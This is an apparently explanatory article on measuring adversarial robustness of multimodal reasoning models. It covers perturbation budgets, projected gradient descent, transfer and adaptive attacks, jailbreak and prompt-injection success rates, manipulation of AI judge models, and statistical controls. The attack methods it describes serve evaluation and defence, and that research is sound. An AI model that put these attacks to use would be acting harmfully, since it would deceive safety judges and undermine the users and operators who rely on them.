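# Adversarial robustness claims for multimodal reasoning models and what they should be compared against

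## What does it mean to call a multimodal reasoning model robust?

A multimodal reasoning model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A user might, for example, give it a photograph of a circuit board and ask which component has failed. Researchers and developers call such a model robust, or more precisely adversarially robust, when an attacker who deliberately alters its input rarely makes it fail. How informative this claim is depends on what the attacker may alter, what counts as a failure, and which result the model's performance is compared with.

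The problem began with image classifiers, neural networks that assign labels to pictures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, credits two 2013 papers with discovering adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to force a wrong output, often through changes too small for a person to see. Ten years later the same weakness appeared in large vision-language models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) altered a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair, which the captioning model BLIP-2 had described correctly, so that BLIP-2 reported a pencil drawing of a sports car. A month later, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used altered images to make open models produce abusive text that their training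 would normally suppress.

Some authors use "robust" without assuming an attacker. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) uses it to mean resistance to disturbances that would not affect human reasoning, such as a misleading opening inserted into the model's chain of thought. A model can do well on that test and badly against an image that an attacker has optimised to mislead it, or the reverse.

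### From pixels to an answer

Most open models that accept images share a design that Carlini and colleagues described in 2023. A vision encoder, often CLIP, turns the image into numerical features. A smaller component, the projection, converts those features into token embeddings, the same kind of vector that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a research model used in many robustness experiments, connects a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B in this way.

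Reasoning adds a stage at the end. In the notation of *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model takes an image *I* and a question *Q*, generates a chain of steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ, and then gives a final answer *y*. Each step becomes part of the input to the next, so an altered image can change the answer directly or corrupt an early step, such as the reading of a label, from which the later steps follow logically. Some newer models keep the intermediate steps as internal vectors instead of text. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) shows one case in which a nearly invisible image change misled such a model, and the model's internal zooming and highlighting operations did not recover the evidence.

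An attacker can adjust an image's pixels, write words into the picture, rephrase the question, or place text on a web page that the model will consult. Someone who controls training can also implant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that later causes a false chain of reasoning. Tests with adversarial images alter only what the model receives in use, not its training.

Attackers favour images because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an algorithm can adjust them in small steps towards the output the attacker wants. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted this way. When Carlini and colleagues ran two existing text-optimising attacks against Vicuna, the better one succeeded in 8% of attempts, whereas they could easily control the output using images.

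### The threat model and the perturbation budget

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues treats it as part of the robustness claim, because without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example by swapping the picture for a different one. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a threat model suited to a reasoning model. The attacker wants a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, has full knowledge of the model, and may alter the image imperceptibly but not the text.

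An attack can be untargeted, which succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, or targeted, which succeeds only if the model gives the particular output the attacker chose in advance. For a classifier, we can test whether a targeted attack succeeded by checking that the predicted label is the same as the target label. For a model that writes sentences, Zhao and colleagues instead had to measure how closely the text matches the target, and the choice of measure affects the result.

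The permitted change usually takes the form of a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. In the notation of Wang and colleagues:

max |*v*_org − *v*_adv| ≤ ε

Here *v*_org is the original image, *v*_adv is the altered one, and ε is the budget. The maximum runs over every value in the image, so the rule limits how much any one value can change but not how many values can change. This is an ℓ∞ constraint.

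Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software commonly rescales to between 0 and 1, so budgets are written as fractions. A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 4 steps, or about 1.6% of the range, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 116 to 124. At 16/255, the limit is about 6.3%, and the same value could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The attacker can make changes of this size to all 338,688 values in a 336 by 336 pixel colour image at once. Two papers that both report "imperceptible" attacks can easily differ fourfold in budget.

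Real attackers have no reason to respect this constraint. They can rotate a picture, cover part of it or paste something in. Carlini and colleagues concede in the 2019 guide that this model of attack is very limited, but defend it because a system that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A good score is weaker evidence than a poor one, because a system that passes may still fail elsewhere.

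### How projected gradient descent finds an adversarial image

Random noise within the budget seldom does much harm, so the attacker has to search for changes that do. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the main tool for both attack and defence. PGD uses a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss, while the attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

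1. Begin at a random point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Run the model on that image and the question, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that would raise the loss.
4. Move every value by one small fixed step α in its own direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
5. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
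6. Return to step 2 until the loss stops rising or the iterations run out.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) )

With a budget of 4, the red value of 120 from the earlier example can rise to at most 124. If the random start puts it at 122, the step is 1 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the attack moves it to 123, then 124, then 125, and the projection returns it to 124. A targeted attack reverses the sign of each step, because the attacker is lowering the loss on the text they want the model to produce.

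Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture concerned small classifiers, and it assumes that the attacker has chosen the right loss. For a reasoning model, it is unclear which loss is right, because the model writes a long passage of reasoning before its answer and an attacker can target the answer alone or the reasoning as well. Wang and colleagues tried both, with a separate loss for each.

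Longer outputs also take more computation to attack. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2023 that working backward through generated text requires going through one run of the network for each token. They targeted only the first few tokens instead, since a model that had begun a harmful reply tended to continue it. It is not obvious that this shortcut would work on a model that writes thousands of tokens before it commits to an answer, so a weak attack on such a model may reflect the attacker's limited compute more than the model's resistance.

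### White-box, transfer and adaptive attacks

PGD needs the gradients of the model under attack. An attack is white-box when the attacker has access to the model's gradients and parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this as the most common setting in the research literature, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate estimate of how well a defence works. This setting also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from security engineering, that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works.

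Commercial developers rarely release their models' parameters, so outsiders use transfer attacks. In the procedure Zhao and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a target description, such as a sea otter with a pearl earring, and has a public image generator draw it. The attacker then alters an unrelated photograph, within the perturbation budget, until a public encoder such as CLIP produces similar features for both images. They submit the altered photograph to the model they cannot inspect, in the hope that its encoder has similar weaknesses. The attack works better the more the two models resemble each other. An attacker who can query the model repeatedly can also estimate its gradients by trying many small random changes and comparing the replies.

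Accuracy can differ greatly between the two settings. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and more than 64% against transfer attacks. A reader who saw only the transfer result would overestimate the network's resistance by some 18 percentage points.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker not only has access to the model but also designs the attack to defeat its particular defence. The classic reason for requiring adaptive attacks is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless for finding adversarial images but does not remove those images. PGD then fails and the reported accuracy is high, but an attacker who obtains the gradients in some other way still breaks the model. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call tests against non-adaptive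 attacks "of very limited utility".

A robustness claim depends on how much the attacker is assumed to know. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added random noise to each image before a standard LLaVA model processed it. Accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, and it stayed there when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies. They state that the result does not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker, and they present the noise as a practical defense for cases where the attacker lacks some of the details.

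An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues constructed cases in which they knew a harmful text input existed. The leading text attacks, whose failures had looked like evidence of safety, did not find it.

### Four claims that share one word

Papers and developers attach the word "robust" to at least four different achievements.

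| The claim | Who attacks | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model still answers correctly | Someone who alters the image | Any wrong answer |
| The model does not describe an attacker's chosen content | Someone who alters the image | Output that matches the chosen content |
| The model does not comply with a harmful request | The user | Output that supplies forbidden material |
| The model does not obey instructions planted in an image | A third party, while the user is honest | The model carries out the planted instruction |

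The attacker's position matters as much as the goal. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants forbidden output and has no need to hide the attack, from a malicious third party, who inserts material into data that an honest user passes to the model. A perturbation budget makes sense when somebody might notice the alteration. It has little relevance to a user attacking their own session or to a legible instruction typed into a screenshot.

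A model that meets one of these claims need not meet the others, and in experiments it often does not. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA a vision encoder trained on attacked images and text. At a budget of 8/255, the model largely resisted attempts to make it produce a chosen caption. But at the same budget, their strongest untargeted attack, which aimed only to make the captions worse, cut the model's average score from 96.1 to 41.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. The targeted test covered only 25 images, so the direction of the contrast is more certain than its size.

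Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested several of the claims on OpenAI's o1 family of reasoning models while varying how much the models reasoned. When they planted instructions in the text of web pages, more reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings. When an automated attacker reworded requests for harmful information, they found little evidence that more reasoning helped. They attributed this to a mismatch between their grading tool and the models' policies, since many reworded requests no longer asked for anything clearly forbidden. Even if they are right, the web-page result does not support a claim about harmful requests. It also does not show what happens when the planted instruction is in an image, where the model must first extract the words from pixels.

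The claims are still partly related. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, models with robust vision encoders also produced much less toxic text when altered images accompanied harmful prompts, although they were not trained for this. A plausible explanation is that both kinds of attack pass through the same encoder. Attacks that use only text or a visibly harmful picture do not depend on fragile features in the encoder, so there is no reason to expect a more robust encoder to protect against them.

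### Accuracy, attacked accuracy and attack success

Three measures account for most published results. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model answers correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still answers correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. For open-ended text, researchers often use a judge model or a score threshold to decide whether an output achieves that goal.

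Attacked accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Under a targeted attack, the model can give a wrong answer that is not the attacker's answer, which lowers attacked accuracy but does not count as a successful attack. Results also depend on which inputs are attacked. Wang and colleagues attacked only questions that each model had answered correctly with reasoning switched on, which fixes clean accuracy with reasoning at 100%. On one question set, MiniGPT4-7B without reasoning got 61% of those questions right before any attack. Comparing only the attacked accuracies of the two conditions would miss this difference in clean accuracy.

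A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions about images, first without an attack and then under the same untargeted attack, which never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 180 (90%) | 100 (50%) |
| Correct under attack | 90 (45%) | 80 (40%) |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 45 points | 10 points |
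| Attack success on questions first answered correctly | 50% | 20% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B under attack, but the attack also lowers its accuracy much more. An operator who expects constant attack and wants as many right answers as possible should choose Model A. A researcher who wants to know how much damage the attacker can do will report that Model B is more robust. Both are correct, and they no longer disagree once each says whether they are comparing accuracy under attack or the drop in accuracy.

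Published results show the same pattern. Malik and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, at a budget of 4/255. The version with the strongest encoder fell from 42.3% to 32.1%. Another, whose encoder had learned from attacked images without accompanying text, fell from 9.8% to 7.5%. The second model was almost useless for the task, yet it lost only 2.3 points against the first model's 10.2 and kept a slightly larger share of its original score.

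In the extreme case, a model ignores the image altogether, so altering pixels cannot change its answers and its accuracy does not drop. This is a particular concern with reasoning models. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* cites earlier findings that long chains of thought can shift a model's attention from the image toward its own text. If a model's accuracy falls less under attack when it reasons for longer, it may have corrected for the altered pixels, or it may have stopped relying on the image. Clean accuracy on questions that require the image helps distinguish the two explanations.

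## How are successful attacks counted, and how far can the number be trusted?

An attack success rate depends on what researchers count as an attempt and as a success. These choices can change the reported rate by more than the difference between two models, even when the models and images stay the same.

### Which images belong in the denominator

Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, attack only the questions a model first answered correctly, because an attacker gains nothing by changing an answer that is already wrong. They tested LLaVA on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense about a photograph. Under one attack, which targeted only the letter of the final answer, LLaVA still answered 36.2% of the attacked questions correctly. An operator can't use this figure directly as LLaVA's overall accuracy under attack, because it excludes the questions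 LLaVA gets wrong without any attack.

The conversion takes one multiplication:

accuracy under attack over all images = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that survive

Suppose LLaVA's clean accuracy is 60%. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 600 correctly, and 36.2% of those, or 217, stay correct under attack. Its accuracy under attack over all images is therefore 21.7%. If its clean accuracy were 80%, the result would be 29.0%. In both cases, the attack success rate on the questions it initially answered correctly is 63.8%. This calculation counts every initially wrong answer as wrong under attack, which is correct if the attacker leaves those images alone.

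Selection can also bias a comparison. The questions are ones the model answered correctly with reasoning, so only that condition starts at 100%. OpenFlamingo, another open model, answered only 34.6% of its selected science questions correctly without reasoning, before any attack. Under the attack on the answer letter, its accuracy fell to 3.7% without reasoning and 34.7% with it, a gap of 31 points. Relative to its accuracy before the attack, the model retained about 11% without reasoning and 35% with it, a gap of 24 points. The model still does better with reasoning, but part of the 31-point gap comes from the different starting accuracies.

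Lucky guesses also distort the count. A model that knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 62.5% right, and one in five of those correct answers will be a guess. If a harmless change to the image makes the model guess again, only about a quarter of those lucky guesses will still be right, so accuracy on the questions it first got right will fall from 100% to about 85% without any attack. Rerunning those questions with random noise in place of the attack would show how much of a reported drop comes from guessing.

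### How similar is similar enough?

A script can check a multiple-choice answer, but a judge model is often used to check a free-form description of an image. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used a judge model to test FRA-Attack, a targeted transfer attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They paired 1,000 source images with 1,000 unrelated target images and scored each pair as follows.

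1. The attacker alters the source image so that public encoders produce features similar to those of the target image.
2. The model under attack receives the altered image and the request "Describe this image."
3. The same model describes the target image.
4. The judge model, GPT-4o, reads both descriptions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1.
5. The attack counts as a success if the rating is above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the main results.

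The judge's instructions assign 1.0 to descriptions nearly identical in meaning, 0.5 to 0.7 to those with the same subject but different perspectives or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to those that are related but not highly similar. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires the model to report roughly the right subject, while a threshold of 0.9 requires something close to the same description.

Yuan and colleagues also published results at three other thresholds. The table gives FRA-Attack's success rate for the same models and image pairs.

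| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |

As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the attack success rate falls from 76.8% to 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 44.5% to 3.8% for GPT-5.4. The appropriate threshold depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a content filter to mistake one object for another may need to match only the subject, but planting a specific false detail requires a much closer match.

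The comparison between models also changes. At 0.5, Claude Opus 4.6 is 32 points worse than GPT-5.4, or 1.7 times as vulnerable. At 0.9, the gap falls to 8 points, but the ratio rises to 3.2. Gemini 3 Flash looks less robust than GPT-5.2 at 0.5 and very slightly more robust at 0.7.

Yuan and colleagues state that attack methods rank in the same order at every threshold, but their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are an exception. FRA-Attack beats M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier method, by 67.4% to 65.9% at a threshold of 0.5, but loses by 45.5% to 48.6% at 0.7 and by 5.2% to 5.4% at 0.9. They report that results vary by 2 to 3 points between runs with different random seeds, so it is probably best to treat the two attacks as tied on this model.

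Success rates at any threshold also need a baseline, which is the rate that failed attacks would score anyway. AttackVLM, the 2023 transfer method of Zhao and colleagues, succeeded at the 0.5 threshold in 16% of cases on Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 1% on every other model that Yuan and colleagues tested. At 0.9 it scored 10.0% on Gemma, the same as M-Attack-V2 and slightly more than FRA-Attack. Something about Gemma's descriptions probably leads the judge to rate unrelated pairs as similar, though Gemma could also be unusually vulnerable to this older attack. Comparing descriptions of the unaltered source images with those of the targets would show which explanation is right, and subtracting the resulting baseline would make the rates for different models easier to compare.

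Average similarity does not depend on the threshold. It was 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.41 for GPT-5.4. But an average of 0.5 could mean that every description was half right, or that half were perfect and half were unrelated.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a keyword test, which counts how many of up to three nouns from the target description appear in the description of the altered image. They present it as a check that doesn't depend on a judge, although GPT-4o still chooses the nouns. For Claude Opus 4.6, at least one noun appeared in 92% of cases, a majority in 76%, and all of them in 28%. The measured success rate depends on the strictness of the rule as much as it did with the judge.

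### Repeated attempts and worst responses

A success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model resists 95% of individual attempts, so that *p* is 5%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

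Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Some images are much easier to attack than others. If the average is 5% because attacks always work on one image in twenty and never on the rest, 25 attempts succeed no more often than one. If half the images can't be attacked and attacks on the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 5%, but at least one of 25 attempts succeeds on 46% of images, instead of the 72% the formula gives. Sending an identical image again may also produce the same answer.

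The formula can also underestimate the danger if the attacker learns from its failures. The automated attacker that Zaremba and colleagues used against OpenAI's o1 models had up to 25 attempts at each task. After every failure, it received a description of the model's response, then reasoned about what to try next, so its later attempts may well have had a better chance than its first. A success rate from this kind of test can't be compared with one from an attack that gets a single try.

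Studies can also report how many attempts a successful attack takes. Zaremba and colleagues had forty human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort. The testers needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the average would be 1/*p*, so these figures would correspond to success rates of about 9% and 4% per attempt. But the testers learned as they went, and each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. The three intermediate levels averaged between 15.6 and 16.8 attempts, and such small differences are weak evidence about which level is safer.

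Averages over many attacks can hide a few that reliably work. Zaremba and colleagues combined each of 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or framing a request to get around a model's safety training. They used a measure called goodness@0.1, which takes the mean safety score of the worst 10% of responses to each request and averages those means over all requests. If a model gives 31 perfectly safe responses to a request and 4 completely unsafe ones, its ordinary average is 0.89, but its goodness@0.1 is 0. The measure describes an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best on each request and picks one of them at random.

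Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30% of a set of images. An attacker who can choose among them for each image will succeed on 30% of the set if all three work on the same images, and on 90% if no two work on the same image. Researchers can't tell which is the case from the three separate success rates, so they have to count an image as robust only if the model withstands every attack on it.

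### How many images are enough?

Any rate measured on a sample of images is uncertain, because a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent images, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 200 images and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.035 and the 95% confidence interval extends 6.9 points either way, from about 43% to 57%. With 1,000 images at the same accuracy, it extends 3.1 points either way. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images, which requires a lot of compute when each image needs hundreds of optimisation steps.

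Yuan and colleagues tuned FRA-Attack on a subset of 100 image pairs, where its success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was 82%. On all 1,000 pairs, the rate was 76.8%. A gap of about 5 points is unsurprising, since the margin of error for 100 pairs is about 8 points either way.

The approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it gives an interval of almost no width. An attack that fails on all 100 images has a measured success rate of zero, but a true rate of up to about 3% would still produce that result at least one time in twenty. By the same standard, the true rate could be as high as 11% after 25 failures in a row.

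These intervals cover only the choice of images, not the random starting point of the attack or the chance that a stronger attack exists.

Most robustness claims compare two conditions, such as low and high reasoning effort, on the same images. A paired test is better suited to this than two separate intervals, because much of the uncertainty comes from some images being harder than others, and that affects both conditions alike. Suppose a model under attack answers 100 of 200 questions correctly at low effort and 112 at high effort. Treated as two unrelated samples, the 6-point difference has an uncertainty of nearly 10 points either way, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the individual answers break down like this:

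| | Correct at high effort | Wrong at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct at low effort** | 96 | 4 |
| **Wrong at low effort** | 16 | 84 |

McNemar's test compares the two conditions using only the questions whose outcome changed between them. Here, 180 questions had the same outcome in both conditions, and 16 of the other 20 changed in favour of high effort. If effort made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1% of the time. The test can't be run from the totals alone. If 56 questions had changed in favour of high effort and 44 against, the totals would still be 112 and 100, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

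Yuan and colleagues tested every commercial model on the same 1,000 pairs, so their data would suit a paired test. Their published totals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at the 0.5 threshold differ by 2.4 points, which is too little to rank the two models without the results for individual pairs.

### Can the judge be fooled or mistaken?

A judge model that looks at images can itself be attacked. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that directly score an image's safety or how well it matches a written description. They altered images within a budget of 8/255 so that an open model would more readily confirm that the desired content was present, and its internal features would resemble those of images that normally score highly.

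When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the judge, the attack raised average scores by 9 to 14 points out of 100 on six methods of scoring image quality. Random noise changed the same scores by less than one point and blurring lowered them, so the increase was not simply the result of changing the picture in any way. Safety scores could rise much more. On 750 unsafe images, with one short scoring prompt, the average rose from 27.9 to 83.3. The effect also varied between scoring methods. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, one quality score rose from 63.0 to 98.6 and another only from 89.2 to 89.9.

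The attack barely transferred to GPT-5, a commercial judge. Images computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised GPT-5's average scores by 0.02 to 0.7 points on three scoring methods. Random noise moved the open judge's scores by about as much, though Wang, Pang and colleagues describe the GPT-5 result as robust transfer. Their results show that an attacker who has the judge's parameters can manipulate it, and that some of the effect carries over to a larger model of the same family. The results are weak evidence that GPT-5 can be manipulated in this way.

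Simple defences helped until the attacker planned for them. On one scoring method, unaltered images averaged 75.4 and attacked images averaged 89.0. Random cropping lowered the attacked average to 79.9, but when the attacker accounted for such processing while computing the perturbation, the average after cropping was 87.8.

If the judge sees the same altered image as the model it is grading, and the two have similar vision encoders, the judge may make the same mistake and mark a wrong answer as correct. The model would then look more robust than it is. This problem doesn't directly affect the FRA-Attack results, because GPT-4o judged them by reading only the two descriptions and never saw the altered image.

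Judges also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, which researchers can measure by comparing their verdicts with people's. Agreement depends on the task. In the web-page experiment of Zaremba and colleagues, an attack succeeded if the model output the single word "COMPROMISED", and the grading model agreed with human evaluators every time. On requests for harmful information, Zaremba and colleagues report that human evaluators often struggled to agree, for instance over whether a response gave general background or enough detail to help someone do harm. A judge can't be more reliable than the human standard it is checked against, so more data won't remove this uncertainty from success rates on such requests.

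Even a judge that usually agrees with people can distort a low success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds in 100 of 2,000 cases, or 5%, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly reports success in 5% of the failures. It will count 90 real successes and 95 false ones, for a reported rate of 9.25%, nearly double the true rate. If the attack succeeded half the time, the same judge would report 47.5%, which is close to correct. The more robust a model is, the larger the share of reported successes that may be the judge's errors.

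Overall agreement does not reveal the problem. The judge in this example agrees with people in almost 95% of cases, but a judge that *never* reported a success would do marginally better, at exactly 95%. A study therefore needs to give the two error rates separately, measured on a random sample of outputs that people have also labelled. With those, a reader can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

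In the example this is (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives back the true 5%.

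## Would random noise, misleading text or a hard photograph cause the same failures?

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly with ordinary images and 50% after an attacker alters the images. The attacker's search may have caused the 30-point drop, but the model might do nearly as badly on any image with that much noise. It might also have been getting many of its answers from the wording of the questions. To separate these explanations, researchers need controls, which are tests on the same questions without an optimised attack.

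### What each control rules out

The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| What the model receives | Accuracy | Explanation that the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 80% | |
| Image with random noise of equal size | 78% | Any change this large causes the failures |
| Blurred or compressed image | 74% | Ordinary loss of quality causes the failures |
| No image | 45% | The model answers from the text alone |
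| Image with an optimised perturbation | 50% | |

Random noise lowers accuracy by only 2 points here, so the other 28 points of the attack's 30-point drop depend on which way the attacker moved each pixel, not on how much the pixels changed. Compression lowers accuracy by 6 points, a loss an operator would see without any attacker. The model still gets 45% without the image, so the image adds 35 points and the attack removes 30 of them. If accuracy under attack fell below 45%, the model would do better with no image than with the altered one.

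The missing-image control matters most when researchers compare two levels of reasoning effort. Suppose that with more reasoning the same model still scores 80% on unaltered images but now scores 65% under attack. The drop has halved, from 30 points to 15. But if the model now scores 60% without the image, the image adds only 20 points, and the attack removes 75% of that gain, compared with 86% before. Most of the apparent improvement comes from relying less on the image. Because a model may refuse to answer when the image is missing, researchers can instead use a blank image or one from another question, which keeps the form of the input the same.

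Random noise can be smaller than a PGD perturbation with the same budget ε, because PGD often pushes many values to the limit. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to +ε has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, or about 58% of the limit. For a budget of 16/255, that is about 9/255. A stricter control moves every value by the full ε, up or down at random. Even this noise lacks the edges and textures that an optimised perturbation often contains.

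In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether a perturbation's effect depends on how it lines up with the image, rather than just its strength and texture. They computed perturbations against ten image classifiers at a budget of 32/255 and tested them on two others. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of image and the test. The researchers then flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same strength and much the same texture, but no longer lines up with the objects in the picture. It changed the two classifiers' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images, which is strong evidence that the original attacks depended on that alignment.

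### Photographs that nobody altered

Some papers call inputs adversarial even when nobody has optimised them. Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-capable version of o1 on two collections that they group together as adversarial. The images in Attack-Bard carry pixel changes from a transfer attack. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen by adversarial filtering, in which collectors start with a large pool of pictures and keep those that an existing classifier gets wrong.

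A filtered collection can make one model look more robust than another when it isn't. If two classifiers are each 80% accurate on ordinary photographs, and collectors keep only the pictures that Classifier A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the new collection. If Classifier B gets half of those pictures wrong, it scores 50%, even though it is no better than A on ordinary photographs. The score depends partly on how closely a model resembles the one used for filtering.

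ImageNet-A also has no clean version, so comparing it with ordinary ImageNet means comparing different pictures. Attack-Bard includes the unaltered original of every image, which lets researchers measure how much the perturbation lowers accuracy on the same pictures. Zaremba and colleagues report that o1's accuracy on ImageNet-A generally improves with more reasoning. This shows that the model becomes better at recognising hard photographs, but it is little evidence of how o1 would withstand an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for it. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that neither Attack-Bard nor ImageNet-A was adapted to the models they tested.

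### How much do hand-written variations cost?

People can also write variations by hand. The most systematic example is RoMMath, a test of mathematical reasoning with diagrams, plots and tables. In *Are MLLMs Robust Against Adversarial Perturbations?*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2025) collected 600 high-school problems in geometry, functions and statistics, and checked that each required both the text and the image. Annotators then wrote seven variations of every problem, for a total of 4,800 examples including the originals. A second annotator reviewed each example, and these reviews led to 451 revisions.

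The seven kinds of variation came from a pilot in which five annotators and two of the researchers tried to make GPT-4o fail on 30 problems it could solve. They collected 231 suitable examples and sorted them into categories. The table shows how accuracy changed in each category, averaged over all 17 models that Zhao, Gan and colleagues tested. The models averaged 42.0% on the original problems.

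| Variation | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rarer synonyms | −2.0 points |
| Sentence structure | Facts in a different order | −2.0 |
| More complicated meaning | A more convoluted statement of the problem | −1.8 |
| Distracting text | A false hint that a theorem will help | −3.2 |
| Low-level image change | Different colours or contrast, slight noise | −2.5 |
| Text moved into the image | The question appears only in the picture | −9.9 |
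| Distracting image content | Irrelevant lines or symbols | −5.5 |

Moving the text into the picture lowers scores nearly twice as much as the worst kind of distraction, although Zhao, Gan and colleagues single out distracting content as the cause of significant losses. This change partly tests how well a model reads. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 47.7% to 24.0% on it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell only from 59.8% to 56.3%. A model that fails here may reason well about a diagram but read text in images badly.

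The size of the drop varied widely between models. Averaged over all seven variations, InternVL2.5-8B fell from 55.7% to 47.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 49.7% to 49.5%. The low-level image changes are the closest thing in RoMMath to the noise control described above. With them, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.1 points lower and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.8 points higher. All 17 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

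RoMMath measures sensitivity to variation rather than resistance to an attacker, because nobody searched for the version of each problem that would make a given model fail. The pilot did include such a search, but only against GPT-4o and only to decide on the categories. Annotators then wrote one variation of each kind for every problem, and all the models received the same set. Some variations helped, as when more complicated wording raised Llama 3.2 Vision 11B's score from 38.3% to 43.8%. An attacker would discard those and try others. Each average also covers only one kind of variation, so the averages don't show how many problems a model solves in all eight versions.

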